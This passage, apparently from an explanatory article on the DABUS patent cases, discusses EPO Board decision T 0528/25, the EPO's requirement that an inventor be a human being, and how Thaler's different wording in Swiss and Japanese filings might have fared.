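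The Board therefore never decided whether his name alone would be enough. It may still have to, because Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026) reports that a further divisional application is on file. The post also points out that the Board asked for a "legally capable person", not a human being, and raises the possibility that this leaves a little room for AI inventors if some country one day gives AI agents legal rights. That room seems very limited, because the EPO's rules ask for the inventor's family name and given names, and *AI cannot be named as inventor on patent applications*, the EPO's announcement of the 2021 decision, said that the inventor must be a human being.

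### The wording Thaler never offered in Japan

On 3 August 2021 Thaler told the Swiss patent office that it could name him as the inventor as a last resort. Eight weeks later he told the Japanese patent office that he saw no need to change the form, and the Japanese courts never considered a version that named him as the inventor.

The German wording might have passed the formality check in Japan, because it named Thaler and the Commissioner had ordered him to enter the name of a human being. The Japan Patent Office could still have objected to the words about DABUS, as the EPO did. An examiner could also have refused the application later, because training DABUS on general knowledge and sending its output to his lawyers would probably not have made Thaler an inventor under the Japanese test.
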